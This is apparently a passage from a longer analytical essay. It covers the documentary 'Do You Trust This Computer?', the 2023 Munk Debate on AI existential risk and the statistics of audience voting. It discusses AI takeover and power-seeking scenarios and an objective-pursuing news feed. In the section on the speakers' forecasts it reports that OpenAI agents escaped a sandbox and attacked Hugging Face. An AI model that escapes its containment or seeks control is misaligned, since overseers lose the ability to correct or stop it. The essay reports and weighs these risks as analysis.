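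Tegmark objects that all this may be decades or a century away. Russell replies with the story of Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. Leo Szilard read this the next morning, was annoyed, and within months had worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could do it. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about timing, but not how often this happens or whether experts more often expect a technology too late or too early. Paine could equally have used an example of the opposite error, the scientists who assured Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s.

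Musk seems more precise. He says "We have five years," and then that digital superintelligence will certainly arrive in his lifetime, but he doesn't say what the five years are for. If he meant that superintelligence would exist by 2023, he was wrong, and if he meant the time left to prepare, the claim is hard to check.

Paine returns to present harms after the superintelligence passage, and some of them illustrate misaligned goals better than the drones do. Kosinski explains that the AI behind Facebook's news feed had one task, keeping users engaged, and that it succeeded while spreading false stories that the company's own engineers disliked. This was a real system that pursued its assigned goal with results its makers did not intend. Grassegger describes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users turned racist within 24 hours. Kaplan recalls the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading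 helped wipe a trillion dollars off share prices in minutes.

In the last two cases, though, the damage was limited. Microsoft took Tay offline, and share prices recovered most of their losses the same afternoon. To conclude from these cases that AI could cause extinction, viewers need a reason to think that people could not switch off a more capable system. Gourley says only that it would be hard to unplug something distributed across the planet or the solar system.

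The election material is weaker. Much of it comes from a sales talk by Alexander Nix, the head of the data company Cambridge Analytica, who credits his firm with raising Ted Cruz from below 5 percent to above 35 percent in the 2016 presidential race. Cruz lost, and Nix doesn't estimate how Cruz would have done without the firm. Nolan does hedge, with phrases such as "if we believe the hype". In 2020 Britain's Information Commissioner concluded that the company had mostly used standard methods and had not worked on the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries.

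### Musk's "immortal dictator"

Musk speaks the last words in the film. He says that the least frightening future he can think of is one in which AI is "democratized", because a company or small group with "god-like digital super intelligence" could take over the world. He adds that a human dictator at least dies, whereas an AI would live forever, leaving people with "an immortal dictator from which we could never escape".

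In this passage, Musk first describes a dictatorship of a few people who rule through an AI system, then one in which the system itself is the dictator. Journalists interpreted the passage in different ways. Ducharme (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*, wrote that whoever develops the superintelligence could become the immortal dictator, whereas GeekWire described an evil computer taking control.

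The difference matters because Musk doesn't address alignment. If the owners rule through an obedient machine, they have solved alignment for their own purposes, and the danger is concentrated power. Musk gives no reason why the machine would instead stop serving its owners and rule for itself. His earlier anthill comparison doesn't explain this either, because an AI that cared as little about people as road builders do about ants would have no obvious reason to govern them.

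His preferred future depends on the same question. Spreading AI widely could protect people from a company that wanted to rule the world. It would help much less against a superintelligence that nobody knew how to align, and might give more people the chance to build one.

Musk is right that software doesn't age and that copies can outlast any one computer. A regime run by AI could therefore avoid the succession struggles that bring down many dictatorships. But it would still need electricity, new chips and repairs, and it would have to hold off every rival, so Musk hasn't argued enough for "never". The outcome he describes would count as an existential catastrophe, though not as extinction, since a dictator needs living subjects.

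Nobody on screen answers Musk. Paine cuts to a closing montage, a caption about an industry "with almost no regulations", and a dedication to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had died the month before. The closest thing to a reply comes earlier, when el Kaliouby says that machines will add to human abilities instead of displacing people. Musk also admits that he could be wrong, but he is talking about the need to merge with AI.

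Some of the other interviewees could have disagreed with Musk. Nolan had said on stage with him that some of Musk's fears were overblown, according to Digital Trends' *Documentary ‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ free to stream* (2018), but in the film he says that we have "unleashed forces that we can't control". Ng had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, but Paine uses him only to explain neural networks and the prospects for radiologists. Flick Filosopher's *Do You Trust This Computer? documentary review* also points out the absence of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who thought Musk was wrong. Viewers could easily have concluded that the experts on screen all shared Musk's view.

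### The free weekend and the audience

After the premiere on Thursday 5 April, the film-makers announced that Musk would pay for the film to stream free on their website. Musk said he thought it was important for many people to see it. On Friday he shared the link on Twitter, where he had 21 million followers according to Brown's *Elon Musk Urges People to Watch Chris Paine's A.I. Movie*.

Sources disagree about when the free period ended. The film-makers' announcement, carried by BroadwayWorld, gave Saturday midnight, but Musk tweeted the next day that it would end on Sunday night. Sunday 8 April is almost certainly right, because Valdosta State University's *Elon Musk Wants You to Watch ‘Do You Trust This Computer?’* (2018), a repost of an IndieWire item, is dated that day and describes the film as free "until later tonight". The organisers may have added a day after the announcement.

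The only audience figure comes from Musk, who tweeted on Saturday that the video had received 5 million views in 36 hours, according to Slashdot's *Elon Musk Is Paying For Free Streaming of a New Documentary* (2018). The timing is plausible if the stream opened at the end of Thursday, but no independent count supports the number, and Musk didn't say what counted as a view. The views could have come from far fewer than 5 million people, and fewer still may have reached the final scene. One Slashdot reader's stream froze after about nine minutes. In a fast.ai forum thread, *Do you trust this computer?*, another viewer described starting the film over the weekend and planning to finish it later, but the free period had ended by then.

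There is no known before-and-after survey of the film's viewers. Self-selection was probably strong, since many viewers came through Musk's account, where he had been warning about AI for years.

### Criticism and Paine's defence

Most critics liked the film moderately. Rotten Tomatoes counts 69 percent of 13 reviews as favourable. Critics usually complained that the film tried to cover too much. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ lays out a scary case* (2018) called it lively and alarming but "breezy to a fault", and said it left its witnesses no time to get beyond the basics. The Village Voice's *Elon Musk and Others Ask, “Do You Trust This Computer?”* found the explanations easy to follow, partly because Paine had kept everything "awfully simple".

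The Verge, a technology news site, was harsher. Its review, excerpted on Telescope Film's page for *Do You Trust This Computer?*, acknowledged that the film was engaging and drew attention to an important subject, but called it "more misleading than informative" because Paine had sacrificed too much complexity and detail.

One of Musk's claims supports that verdict. He says that DeepMind's AI has administrator-level access to Google's servers to save energy, and that "a little software update" could let it take control of the whole Google system. The system DeepMind had announced in 2016 had a much narrower job, which was to reduce the energy used to cool data centres. Paine includes nobody from DeepMind to respond, and a viewer new to the subject has no way to tell that the claim needs checking.

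Vice's *‘Do You Trust This Computer’ Is a Documentary That Taught Me Nothing* objected that Paine never pressed his business witnesses about their own work. He films el Kaliouby teaching first-graders to control a device by smiling, without mentioning that her company sells emotion recognition to advertisers. He lets Gourley predict the loss of millions of jobs without asking about Primer, whose first customers included Walmart and the CIA's investment arm. Vice asked why people so well placed to change the outcome talked as though it were inevitable. The question seems fair, especially since Paine ends by complaining about the lack of regulation but never asks them what rules they would accept.

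In a *Director's Statement* of August 2018, Paine wrote that he had made several films about how smart technology could improve the future and wanted this one to explore its "shadow side". He hoped to inspire people to keep technology working for the greater good. He also pointed to signs that public outcry was having an effect, such as Google employees' protests against a Pentagon drone project, though he did not claim that the film had caused them.

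This is a reasonable defence of an introductory film, and the Los Angeles Times review also recommended the film to newcomers. But Paine differs from Musk, his most famous interviewee, on emphasis. Paine calls "the existential threat posed by autonomous weapons" the film's biggest concern, yet he gave Musk the last word and so left viewers with a different concern.

### When the sponsor is also a witness

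Musk had several interests in the subject. Tesla was developing AI for self-driving cars, and he was backing Neuralink, a company that aimed to connect brains to computers. He had also co-founded OpenAI, a competitor of DeepMind, and had since left its board. Musk already knew Paine, whose 2011 film *Revenge of the Electric Car* had followed him during his early years at Tesla.

The last part of the film closely fits these interests. Nolan observes that people are slow at getting information in and out of digital systems. Zilis, who worked for OpenAI, says that our output is particularly slow and that we need better ways to interact with AI. Musk then concludes that people must "either merge with AI or be left behind". Together they make the case for Neuralink's product. No speaker names Neuralink, OpenAI or Tesla, but Musk singles out DeepMind as a danger.

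None of this shows that Musk influenced the editing. The announcement says he paid for the free weekend, which came after Paine had finished the film, and does not list him among the producers. Musk had worried about AI for years, so his fears may have led him to back Neuralink. His financial stake in AI could also make his warning more credible, since a public backlash could have hurt Tesla too.

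Musk's interests matter little when viewers can assess an argument for themselves, as with the anthill comparison, but much more when they have to take his word for something, such as what DeepMind's software could do inside Google, how soon superintelligence will arrive or how many people watched the film. For such claims, Paine needed a witness with no stake in the answer and a caption stating Musk's investments. The same problem can also arise without a sponsor when a film relies on people who run AI companies. Musk does not take part in *The AI Doc*, the 2026 cinema documentary, but FilmSpeak's review complains that its directors failed to challenge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

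People who followed Musk's link in April 2018 knew that he was promoting the film, but later audiences may not know this. ROCO Films' page for *Do You Trust This Computer?*, where schools and other groups can license it, describes him as an "engineer & entrepreneur" and does not mention that he paid for the film's launch.

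## The Munk Debate of June 2023

In June 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian charity that holds public debates, staged a debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The physicist Max Tegmark, who had appeared in *Do You Trust This Computer?* five years earlier, defended the film's warning, with two scientists there to answer him. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* describes a sold-out evening at Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall on 22 June. A week later, Munk Debates released a 93-minute podcast, *Be it Resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat* (2023).

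Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, joined Tegmark in support of the motion. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, opposed it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute. The debate put two founders of modern AI on opposite sides, as Bengio and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton. LeCun and Tegmark both had an interest in the outcome, because LeCun's employer was building AI systems and Tegmark headed the Future of Life Institute, which three months earlier had called for a pause in training the most powerful ones. Mitchell had already opposed a very similar motion on the Munk Debates podcast *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks*.

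The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four speakers before they went on stage, and the transcript (Griffiths, 2023) gives their arguments in their own words. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* is a machine-generated summary of the debate recording, useful for the order and gist of the arguments but not for exact wording.

Each speaker had six minutes to open and three for a rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, and then closing statements. In a phone vote before the speeches, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it. Ninety-two percent also said they might change their minds.

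### Where the four speakers stood

Karl von Wendt, who does public outreach on AI risk, made a table of the speakers' positions soon after the debate. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), von Wendt (2023) admits to being "heavily biased" towards the motion, so his summaries of LeCun and Mitchell call for some caution. A shortened version of the table follows.

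| | Tegmark | Bengio | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is an existential catastrophe? | Above 10% | No figure | As likely as an asteroid wiping us out | Negligible |
| Is superintelligence possible in the foreseeable future? | Yes | Yes, in 5 to 20 years | Yes, but important parts are missing | No |
| Could malicious people cause a catastrophe with AI? | Yes | Yes | No, good people will have better AI | No, AI adds little to existing threats |
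| Could a rogue system cause one? | Yes | Yes | No, people won't build unsafe AI | No, AI will stay below human level for a long time |
| Could people lose power to AI? | Yes | Yes | No, AI will be docile and make people stronger | No, AI will stay below human level for a long time |
| Would a superintelligence seek power? | Yes | Yes | No, people will make it docile | No, AI has no will of its own |

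Von Wendt at first attributed to Bengio a 10 to 50 percent probability of existential catastrophe. Bengio replied underneath that the figure was the probability of superhuman AI, and that it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety. Von Wendt corrected the row. The two probabilities can differ greatly. Someone who thinks superhuman AI has a 50 percent chance of being developed, and a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe if it is, puts the overall risk at 5 percent.

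The opponents disagreed with each other more than the supporters did. Mitchell doubted that machines would overtake people soon enough to plan for. LeCun expected them to, but thought engineers would keep them safe and obedient. This disagreement may have helped them with the audience, since a listener unconvinced by one reason could still accept the other.

### Misuse

Tegmark opened by claiming that the "blast radius" of technology keeps growing, from rocks to bombs to nuclear and biological weapons. His example of misuse was the mass shooter. He told Griffiths that some people want to kill as many others as possible, and that many of them would probably give that goal to a superintelligent system if they had one. The system in this example obeys its owner completely, so solving alignment would not prevent the attack. Bengio thought that once such machines were easy to obtain, somebody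 malicious or misguided would almost certainly give them instructions that could lead to a major catastrophe.

LeCun answered that good people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have more powerful AI. He pointed out that social networks already use AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech. On stage he granted that attackers sometimes have the advantage, but saw no reason to think this would always be true of AI.

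Content moderation is a poor guide to the worst cases. A post deleted an hour late does limited harm, but a vaccine that arrives months after an engineered virus may be too late for most people. LeCun's defence also requires powerful AI systems that good people can rely on, and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *Munk AI debate: confusions and possible cruxes* (2023) that nobody will have such systems if alignment remains unsolved. LeCun also wanted AI to be open source, so that millions of people could check it as they check Wikipedia. Attackers would then have the same software as defenders, whose only advantages would be their numbers and money.

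Mitchell had a better reply. She told Griffiths before the debate that bad actors were the only plausible route to catastrophe, but she doubted that AI gave them a uniquely powerful means of destruction. On stage she argued that information about making weapons is already online, and that an attack on all of humanity would have to get through many layers of institutions and technology. Neither Tegmark nor Bengio seems to have explained how an attack would reach everyone. *Munk Debate on AI commentary*, from the machine learning podcast MLST, also argues that Tegmark gave no credible mechanism for harm on that scale.

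### Rogue systems and the wish to dominate

A system could also cause extinction without anyone intending it. Tegmark compared this to how people have wiped out other species, usually as a by-product of something else, such as cutting down a rainforest to make money.

Mitchell called this kind of scenario a fallacy. She argued that a machine smarter than people in every respect would have the common sense to know that someone who asks it to fix climate change does not want humanity exterminated. One reader of von Wendt's post thought the supporters had missed their chance to reply that such a machine might understand the request without caring about it. Tegmark came close to this reply when he argued that intelligence is a tool that can serve good or bad ends, and that a more intelligent Hitler would have been worse.

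LeCun argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. He told Griffiths that baboons and chimpanzees form hierarchies because they are social animals, while orangutans have no wish to dominate anybody. He added that the people who want to lead are generally not the smartest, and that machines would have a drive to dominate only if people built it into them.

LeCun may be right about drives, but Bengio's argument did not depend on them. Bengio had told Griffiths that a system that protects itself only to reach its goal may also need to control its surroundings, including people. An orangutan with no interest in status still resists being killed. To answer Bengio, LeCun had to show that engineers could give a machine goals that do not lead it to seek control.

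LeCun proposed "objective-driven AI", a design in which a system can act only to satisfy goals and safety limits that its makers have built in. He compared this to laws that align people's interests with the common good. Before the debate he had told Griffiths that his team hadn't built it, "so we don't know if it works". Byrnes thinks it would not work, and would instead produce machines that pursue their own interests with no regard for people. He thinks this is probably the main reason he and LeCun disagree about the risk. If so, much of the debate depended on whether an untested technical design would work, which few people in the hall could have judged from a six-minute speech.

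### Whether anyone would build an unsafe system

LeCun thought the danger would never arise, because if engineers could not make superhuman AI safe, "we're just not going to build it". He compared AI to the turbojet, which became extremely reliable after decades of engineering. He expected developers to start with a system about as clever as a mouse, check that it behaved properly, and only then build a cleverer one.

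Tegmark replied that this kind of gradual improvement works for weaker technologies but not for one that could wipe out humanity. Engineers could learn from jet engine failures because each one killed a limited number of people. LeCun answered that AI would not leap from harmless to superhuman, so developers would encounter failures while systems were still weak. The two sides did not settle whether good behaviour in a weak system is evidence about a much stronger one, and nobody had a superhuman system on which to test that.

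LeCun also had to show that companies would stop if they found they could not make a system safe. He told Griffiths that nobody has an incentive to build dangerous machines because people will not want them, and he gave the example of Project Orion, an American plan for nuclear-powered rockets. But a 1963 treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space did much to end Orion, so it is a better example of governments stopping engineers than of voluntary restraint. Tegmark cited more recent evidence that companies had connected powerful AI to the internet and taught it to write code, although researchers had long advised against both. Bengio brought up the fossil fuel companies, whose pursuit of profit had led them to hide the harm they were doing.

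Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the hall, summed up LeCun's case as "trust us as engineers and scientists". He opposed the motion before and after the debate, but writes in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all* that LeCun made him "very nervous" about trusting scientists to sort out the problems.

Bengio argued that by proposing solutions to the safety problem, LeCun was accepting "that there is a problem that needs to be fixed" (quoted in *Munk Debate on AI*, an online commentary). Byrnes explains the disagreement with an analogy. Fires seldom spread through whole cities today because fire codes and fire departments prevent it. An outsider can therefore say that such fires are not much of a problem, while the fire chief has to treat them as an extremely serious one. LeCun was counting on the success of safety work that Bengio wanted people to take more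 seriously.

### Giving up control by degrees

In Tegmark's last route to extinction, AI replaces people without any attacker or disobedient machine. Companies that replace workers with better AI outcompete those that don't, and the same applies to replacing chief executives, generals and eventually governments. People end up with no control and no economic use. Michie's colleagues had worried about the same gradual delegation in 1972, and Tegmark added competition as the reason nobody can refuse it.

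Mitchell questioned whether companies that handed decisions to AI would do better, given AI's limitations. She and LeCun also argued from history. People had feared that writing would ruin their memories and that calculators would ruin their reasoning, but they adapted each time. LeCun compared AI to the printing press as a technology that makes people smarter.

The supporters answered that when engines took over physical labour, people moved to mental work, but a machine that was better at both would leave them no work to move to. This is a good reply to the calculator comparison, but it is weaker against Mitchell's first objection, because it assumes a superhuman machine and she doubted that one was coming. The two sides never quite agreed on whether to argue from that assumption.

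### Who has to prove what

Mitchell wanted scientific evidence for claims about extinction. She called the supporters' scenarios unfounded speculation, recalled the failed forecasts of superintelligence from the 1950s and 1960s, and compared calls to restrict AI with calls to halt vaccines because of imagined dangers. LeCun added that nobody can disprove a film plot. Bengio took up the philosophers' example of a teapot orbiting among the planets, which nobody can disprove either. He said there was no evidence for the teapot but plenty of evidence that AI systems were getting more capable.

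Tegmark put the burden of proof on the other side. He thought developers of powerful AI should have to convince a regulator that it is safe before selling it, as drug companies must with medicines.

The two demands are compatible. Mitchell was asking what evidence should make people believe that a catastrophe is coming, while Tegmark was asking what evidence a company should need before taking that chance. A regulator can refuse a new drug without believing that it is poisonous. But the drug comparison does not prove the motion, since requiring developers to show safety first would be reasonable even if the risk turned out to be tiny. Byrnes complains that all four speakers and the moderator kept shifting like this from whether the risk exists to what governments should do about it. He had reason to keep the questions apart, because he thinks the risk is very large but was weakly against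 banning big training runs.

### What "poses" left open

*Munk Debate on AI* quotes two remarks that explain much of the confusion. Tegmark said, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent," and LeCun called the risk "negligible". Both can be true, because a risk can be above zero and still be negligible for most purposes. According to von Wendt, when LeCun compared the danger to that of an asteroid, Tegmark gave an asteroid risk of that kind, one in 100 million.

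In his closing statement, Tegmark told the audience that even a small chance of catastrophe was enough to vote for the motion. That reading makes the motion very hard to oppose, but it would also make asteroids an existential threat, and voters could support the motion while claiming very little about AI. LeCun and Mitchell were arguing against the stronger claim that catastrophe is likely enough to affect what researchers should do now. Griffiths told Mitchell that the organisers had deliberately set "a high bar" with the word "existential". That word concerns how bad the outcome must be, and the motion's verb, "poses", does not specify how likely it must be.

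If von Wendt's table is right, Tegmark believed the risk was above 10 percent but defended a much weaker claim on stage. This made tactical sense and spared him from justifying the higher figure. LeCun doesn't seem to have explained where his asteroid comparison came from, and Mitchell declined to give a number. Byrnes thinks the important question was whether the probability is more like 10 percent or "1-in-a-gazillion", and the debate did little to help anyone decide.

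The motion had no time limit either. Byrnes remarks that a meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123 would be an existential threat today, yet the speakers spent much of their time on how soon superhuman AI might arrive and whether large language models would lead to it. Mitchell confined her case to the foreseeable future and told Griffiths, the moderator, that she could not say what AI would be like in 500 years. She also argued against a narrower outcome than the one Griffiths had defined. The definition he read out included permanent destruction of humanity's potential, while she had described an existential risk to him as something that essentially kills everyone.

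Mitchell argued in her opening and closing statements that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes, such as spreading disinformation and bias. Byrnes objects that this assumes the motion is false instead of showing it, because a 10 percent chance of extinction would obviously deserve attention. He also thinks both sides chose their words partly to make one camp look respectable and the other foolish, which doesn't help anyone find the truth even if it may win a debate.

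A different motion might have avoided some of this. *Munk Debate on AI* suggests asking whether researchers should slow work on more capable AI, or whether they should publish their most advanced models as open source. Tegmark did later debate a policy question, in November 2025, when he and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued on Shapira's show about whether to ban superintelligence (*Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*).

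### The vote that failed

At the end, the moderator asked the audience to vote again by phone, using the mobile network because he feared the hall's Wi-Fi would be overloaded. The voting application did not work, so he asked for a show of hands. He called the result a draw for now and promised that everyone who had bought a ticket would get a ballot by email within 24 hours.

Von Wendt first reported that support for the motion had fallen to 61 percent. A reader then posted the organisers' updated totals of 64 percent for and 36 percent against. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a 3-point swing and a win for the opponents, while Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a technology blog's account, says the opponents gained 4 percent. Rounding may explain the difference. For example, if support fell from 67.4 to 63.6 percent, the rounded totals would differ by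 3 points, but the actual drop of 3.8 would round to 4.

Neither figure is large enough to support a firm conclusion, because the organisers did not publish how many people returned the ballot. If 500 randomly chosen ticket holders had replied, chance alone could have moved the total by about 4 points in either direction. The respondents were also not a random sample, since they had to care enough to open an email and fill in a form. By then, they could have read about the debate or argued over it with friends.

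The show of hands is of little help because Von Wendt counted only the hands he could see in the seats behind the stage, which held a small part of the audience. He found almost a tie there, which would mean a much larger swing if the rest of the hall had voted the same way.

### Rival readings of the result

LeCun and Mitchell won as measured by the swing in votes, although nearly two thirds of voters still backed the motion. The reader who posted the updated totals thought the change might be within the margin of error, and noted that very few people seemed to have changed their minds, even though 92 percent had said beforehand that they might. The claim that few changed their minds goes slightly too far, since people may have switched in both directions and cancelled each other out.

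Von Wendt assumed that his side really had been less convincing and tried to work out why. He thought Mitchell's rules of thumb, such as that people have always feared new technology, were familiar to everyone, while the case for the motion was hard to follow without some background. He also suspected that Mitchell's flat dismissal had made LeCun look moderate. He suggested that Bengio appear in future debates with someone more extreme, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, so that Bengio would look moderate instead. Von Wendt called these ideas highly speculative, and the vote could not test them because nobody asked the voters for their reasons.

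Other people judged the debate differently. One of von Wendt's readers thought LeCun and Mitchell made the best points and regretted that the organisers had invited Tegmark. The reader still moved towards Bengio's position, mainly because LeCun and Mitchell had said only things the reader already knew and agreed with.

Gans found all four speakers too superficial to convince him, and thought that Bengio and Mitchell agreed more than they realised. He then offered three arguments that he thought the debate had lacked. A superintelligence would have little reason to fight people for the Earth when most resources lie elsewhere in the universe. It would face its own alignment problem whenever it built a more intelligent successor, which should slow it down. And if hostile superintelligences were common, some from other planets should have reached us by now.

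The second argument deserved a place in the debate because it challenges the idea of a sudden takeoff and does not depend on people being careful. The first is less reassuring than Gans suggests. He accepts that a superintelligence might use "some other control mechanisms" on people instead of killing them, and the moderator's definition also covered that outcome if it was permanent.

### The speakers' forecasts by late 2026

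None of the speakers' forecasts could settle the motion, but some were specific enough to check. LeCun made the boldest one in his interview with Griffiths, where he bet that autoregressive large language models, which write text one small piece at a time, "will disappear" within five years, replaced by more controllable systems that can perhaps reason and plan. About 20 months before that period ends in June 2028, the leading chatbots and coding assistants still run on such models, so the forecast will probably fail.

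Since 2024, developers have trained these models to work through a problem in writing before they answer, so they can use more computation on harder questions. This has reduced one of the weaknesses LeCun named without replacing the models, but he has not changed his general view. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports a later talk in which he said that language models still lack reasoning, planning, lasting memory and an understanding of the physical world. He expected human-level AI within five to ten years, probably from other designs. He could still be right about that, since a technology can dominate the market for years without reaching human level.

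LeCun told Griffiths that developers would keep early systems in a "sandbox", an isolated environment where they could switch them off. He offered this as a reason for confidence about safety, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from such an environment. The harm was nowhere near existential, and LeCun could fairly say that developers learn from failures of this size.

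Mitchell's description of AI is now more out of date than her forecasts. She rightly corrected a newspaper story that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. A person had suggested using the worker and typed everything in, and the model could not access the web. Today's agents browse the web and write and run programs with much less help, so the GPT-4 example is no longer a good reason to doubt that AI can act on its own. She also said that AI would not replace every aspect of people's work in the near future. That has held so far, but like McCarthy, she gave no date by which anyone could prove her wrong.

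Tegmark told Griffiths that many people expected superhuman intelligence within two years, or even by the following year. These were other people's opinions, but he relied on them to call the danger "very imminent". Those dates passed without superhuman intelligence, and most of the researchers Cybernews questioned in October 2026 thought superintelligence still needed a breakthrough. His comments about commercial pressure were better supported. Companies have gone on to sell AI agents that use the internet and write code, the two abilities he said cautious researchers had wanted to withhold.

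Bengio said that superhuman AI might take a few years or a few decades, so his forecast is still open. He also told Griffiths that current systems blurted out answers and needed a way to deliberate first, which researchers might find in a few years or in decades. The first widely used models that reason at length before answering appeared in September 2024, about 15 months after the debate, though researchers still dispute how closely this resembles human deliberation. Bengio's record looks the best of the four debaters', partly because he committed to the least.

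## What audience votes and surveys at live events show

LeCun and Mitchell won in Toronto with most voters still against them because the debate used swing scoring, in which the side that gains more percentage points between the two votes wins. Suppose an audience starts with 10 percent for a motion, 80 percent against and 10 percent undecided, and ends with 30 percent for and 70 percent against. The supporters have gained 20 points and the opponents have lost 10, so the supporters win even though most of the audience still rejects the motion.

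Organisers compare votes taken before and after a debate because a single vote at the end mostly measures what people thought when they arrived. In 2019 an audience of 300 at the Cambridge Union, a student debating society, voted on whether AI would do more harm than good, and 52.1 percent said it would not. If everyone voted, the winning margin was about 12 people. Fortune (2019) wrote that the audience had found the winners more persuasive, but it reported no earlier vote, so the audience may have leaned that way from the start. The audience also wasn't simply choosing between the speakers' own opinions, since Neil Lawrence, who argued that AI would do more harm, said he personally thought it could do "tremendous good".

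Swing scoring is biased in the other direction, because a side that starts with little support has more people to win over. The economist Bryan Caplan, who had just won a debate, complained on Econlib (2020) that you cannot lose if you defend a position nobody holds at the start. That is strictly true only when everyone has to pick a side. If voters can be undecided, the more popular side can still gain more of them.

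*Winning a Debate*, an analysis of 88 debates in the American series Intelligence Squared US, found some evidence of this bias. In seven of the debates, at least 60 percent of the audience supported the motion beforehand, and the opponents won six of them. That sample is small, and there was no similar pattern when the opponents started far ahead. Still, the Toronto motion began with 67 percent support, which may have helped LeCun and Mitchell.

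The analysis also includes a different score, which compares the proportion of people each side converted and reverses the official result in six debates. In one, on whether "safe spaces" are dangerous, 57 percent of the audience supported the motion at the start and 25 percent opposed it. The supporters converted 44 percent of their opponents and lost only 26 percent of their own side to them. They also won over more of the undecided, but they lost under the official rule because 26 percent of the supporters was more people than 44 percent of the opponents. The alternative score is also biased, since a side that starts with at least half the vote nearly always wins under it.

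### How many people changed their minds

After the Toronto debate, Munk Debates (2023) announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. The published totals give only the net change, which is the number of people who left one side minus the number who joined it, so readers cannot tell from them how many people changed their opinions.

Take a hall of 1,000 people in which support for a motion falls from 67 to 64 percent, with nobody undecided and everyone voting twice. The motion had 670 supporters and now has 640. All of these cases produce that result:

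| Moved from against to for | Moved from for to against | Total who changed sides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 130 | 230 |
| 200 | 230 | 430 |
| 330 | 360 | 690 |

The last row is the maximum, because all 330 original opponents have switched. At least three percent of the audience changed sides, and the true share could be far higher.

Many audience members can switch sides in opposite directions without changing the totals. Intelligence Squared US, now called Open to Debate, recorded how individual voters moved in a debate on whether Western democracy was "threatening suicide". According to the organization's *Thoughts From The Lectern*, 8 percent of the audience switched from supporting the motion to opposing it, and another 8 percent switched the other way. The supporters won mainly by attracting undecided voters, whose share fell from 28 to 6 percent.

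### When second votes go missing

A swing can also appear when nobody changes their mind. Suppose again that 670 people in a hall of 1,000 support the motion and 330 oppose it, but only 384 of the supporters and 216 of the opponents vote the second time. The second result is 64 percent in favour. Support seems to have fallen by 3 points because 65 percent of the opponents voted again, compared with 57 percent of the supporters. Rates like these may differ because the losing side is less keen to fill in a form, or because people who have to catch a train happen to hold different views.

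The missing votes also leave the whole hall's final opinion very uncertain. Support for the motion would be 38.4 percent if all 400 people who didn't cast a second vote opposed it, and 78.4 percent if they all supported it. Neither extreme is likely, but a 3-point change is small compared with that 40-point range.

Counting only people who vote both times removes the false swing in the example above, though those who stay to vote twice may still differ from those who leave. The Soho Forum, a New York debating society, does this with a phone app that rejects votes from people who vote only once. Its director, Gene Epstein, writes in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that the app has to reject such votes fairly often.

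Counting only double votes doesn't stop people from voting dishonestly. A supporter can vote against the motion at first and for it at the end to look like a convert. If 30 people in a hall of 1,000 do this, they add 3 points to the swing. Epstein believes that most people vote sincerely and that cheating on the two sides tends to cancel out. Even so, he treats any margin below 5 points as a tie, and 14 of the Forum's first 60 debates had margins that small. In one debate, the side that won by 2.43 points had published a post suggesting that its supporters game the vote. Epstein had no evidence that the post affected the outcome, but the Forum labelled the result "open to question". Epstein sees the voting mainly as a way to add drama to the evening.

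### The 2016 debate on the promise of AI

Intelligence Squared US recorded a much larger swing in its debate on the motion "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence". The debate took place on 9 March 2016, the day a Google program first beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The transcript published by Open to Debate includes the votes taken before and after the debate.

| | Before | After | Change |
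|---|---|---|---|
| For (don't trust) | 30% | 59% | +29 |
| Against (trust) | 41% | 30% | −11 |
| Undecided | 29% | 11% | −18 |

The motion's supporters won easily, and at least 29 percent of the audience must have changed their vote. But the totals don't prove that anyone went from trusting AI to distrusting it. All the undecided voters could have joined the supporters while another 11 percent of the audience moved from opposed to undecided, so 40 percent could have changed their vote without anyone switching sides.

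The swing is also weak evidence of the audience's views on existential risk, because the winning side played that risk down. Andrew Keen, a critic of the internet industry, said a robot takeover was not impossible but was too speculative to be a healthy part of the debate. He wanted the audience to think about jobs and who owns the algorithms. His partner Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, argued that it makes no difference whether a machine that kills people is intelligent or merely broken, because both are badly engineered. That is a fair point about responsibility, but the difference matters for loss of control because an intelligent machine, unlike a broken one, might anticipate an attempt to switch it off.

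On the other side, the sociologist James Hughes also thought an AI catastrophe was a remote possibility. He expected ordinary computer security to help, including the ability to turn off parts of the internet. The moderator, John Donvan, joked that they were in trouble if the debaters agreed with each other, and ended the round.

The vote depended largely on how people read the word "promise" in the motion. Lanier said no serious person could oppose the research itself, and he criticized the stories people told about it. Scientific American's *Is Artificial Intelligence Being Oversold?* treated those stories as the subject of the debate. A voter could therefore support the motion while expecting AI to be useful and harmless. Vice's reporter was among those who changed their votes, because AI no longer seemed likely to save the world, and nothing in the report suggests a new fear that AI would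 end it.

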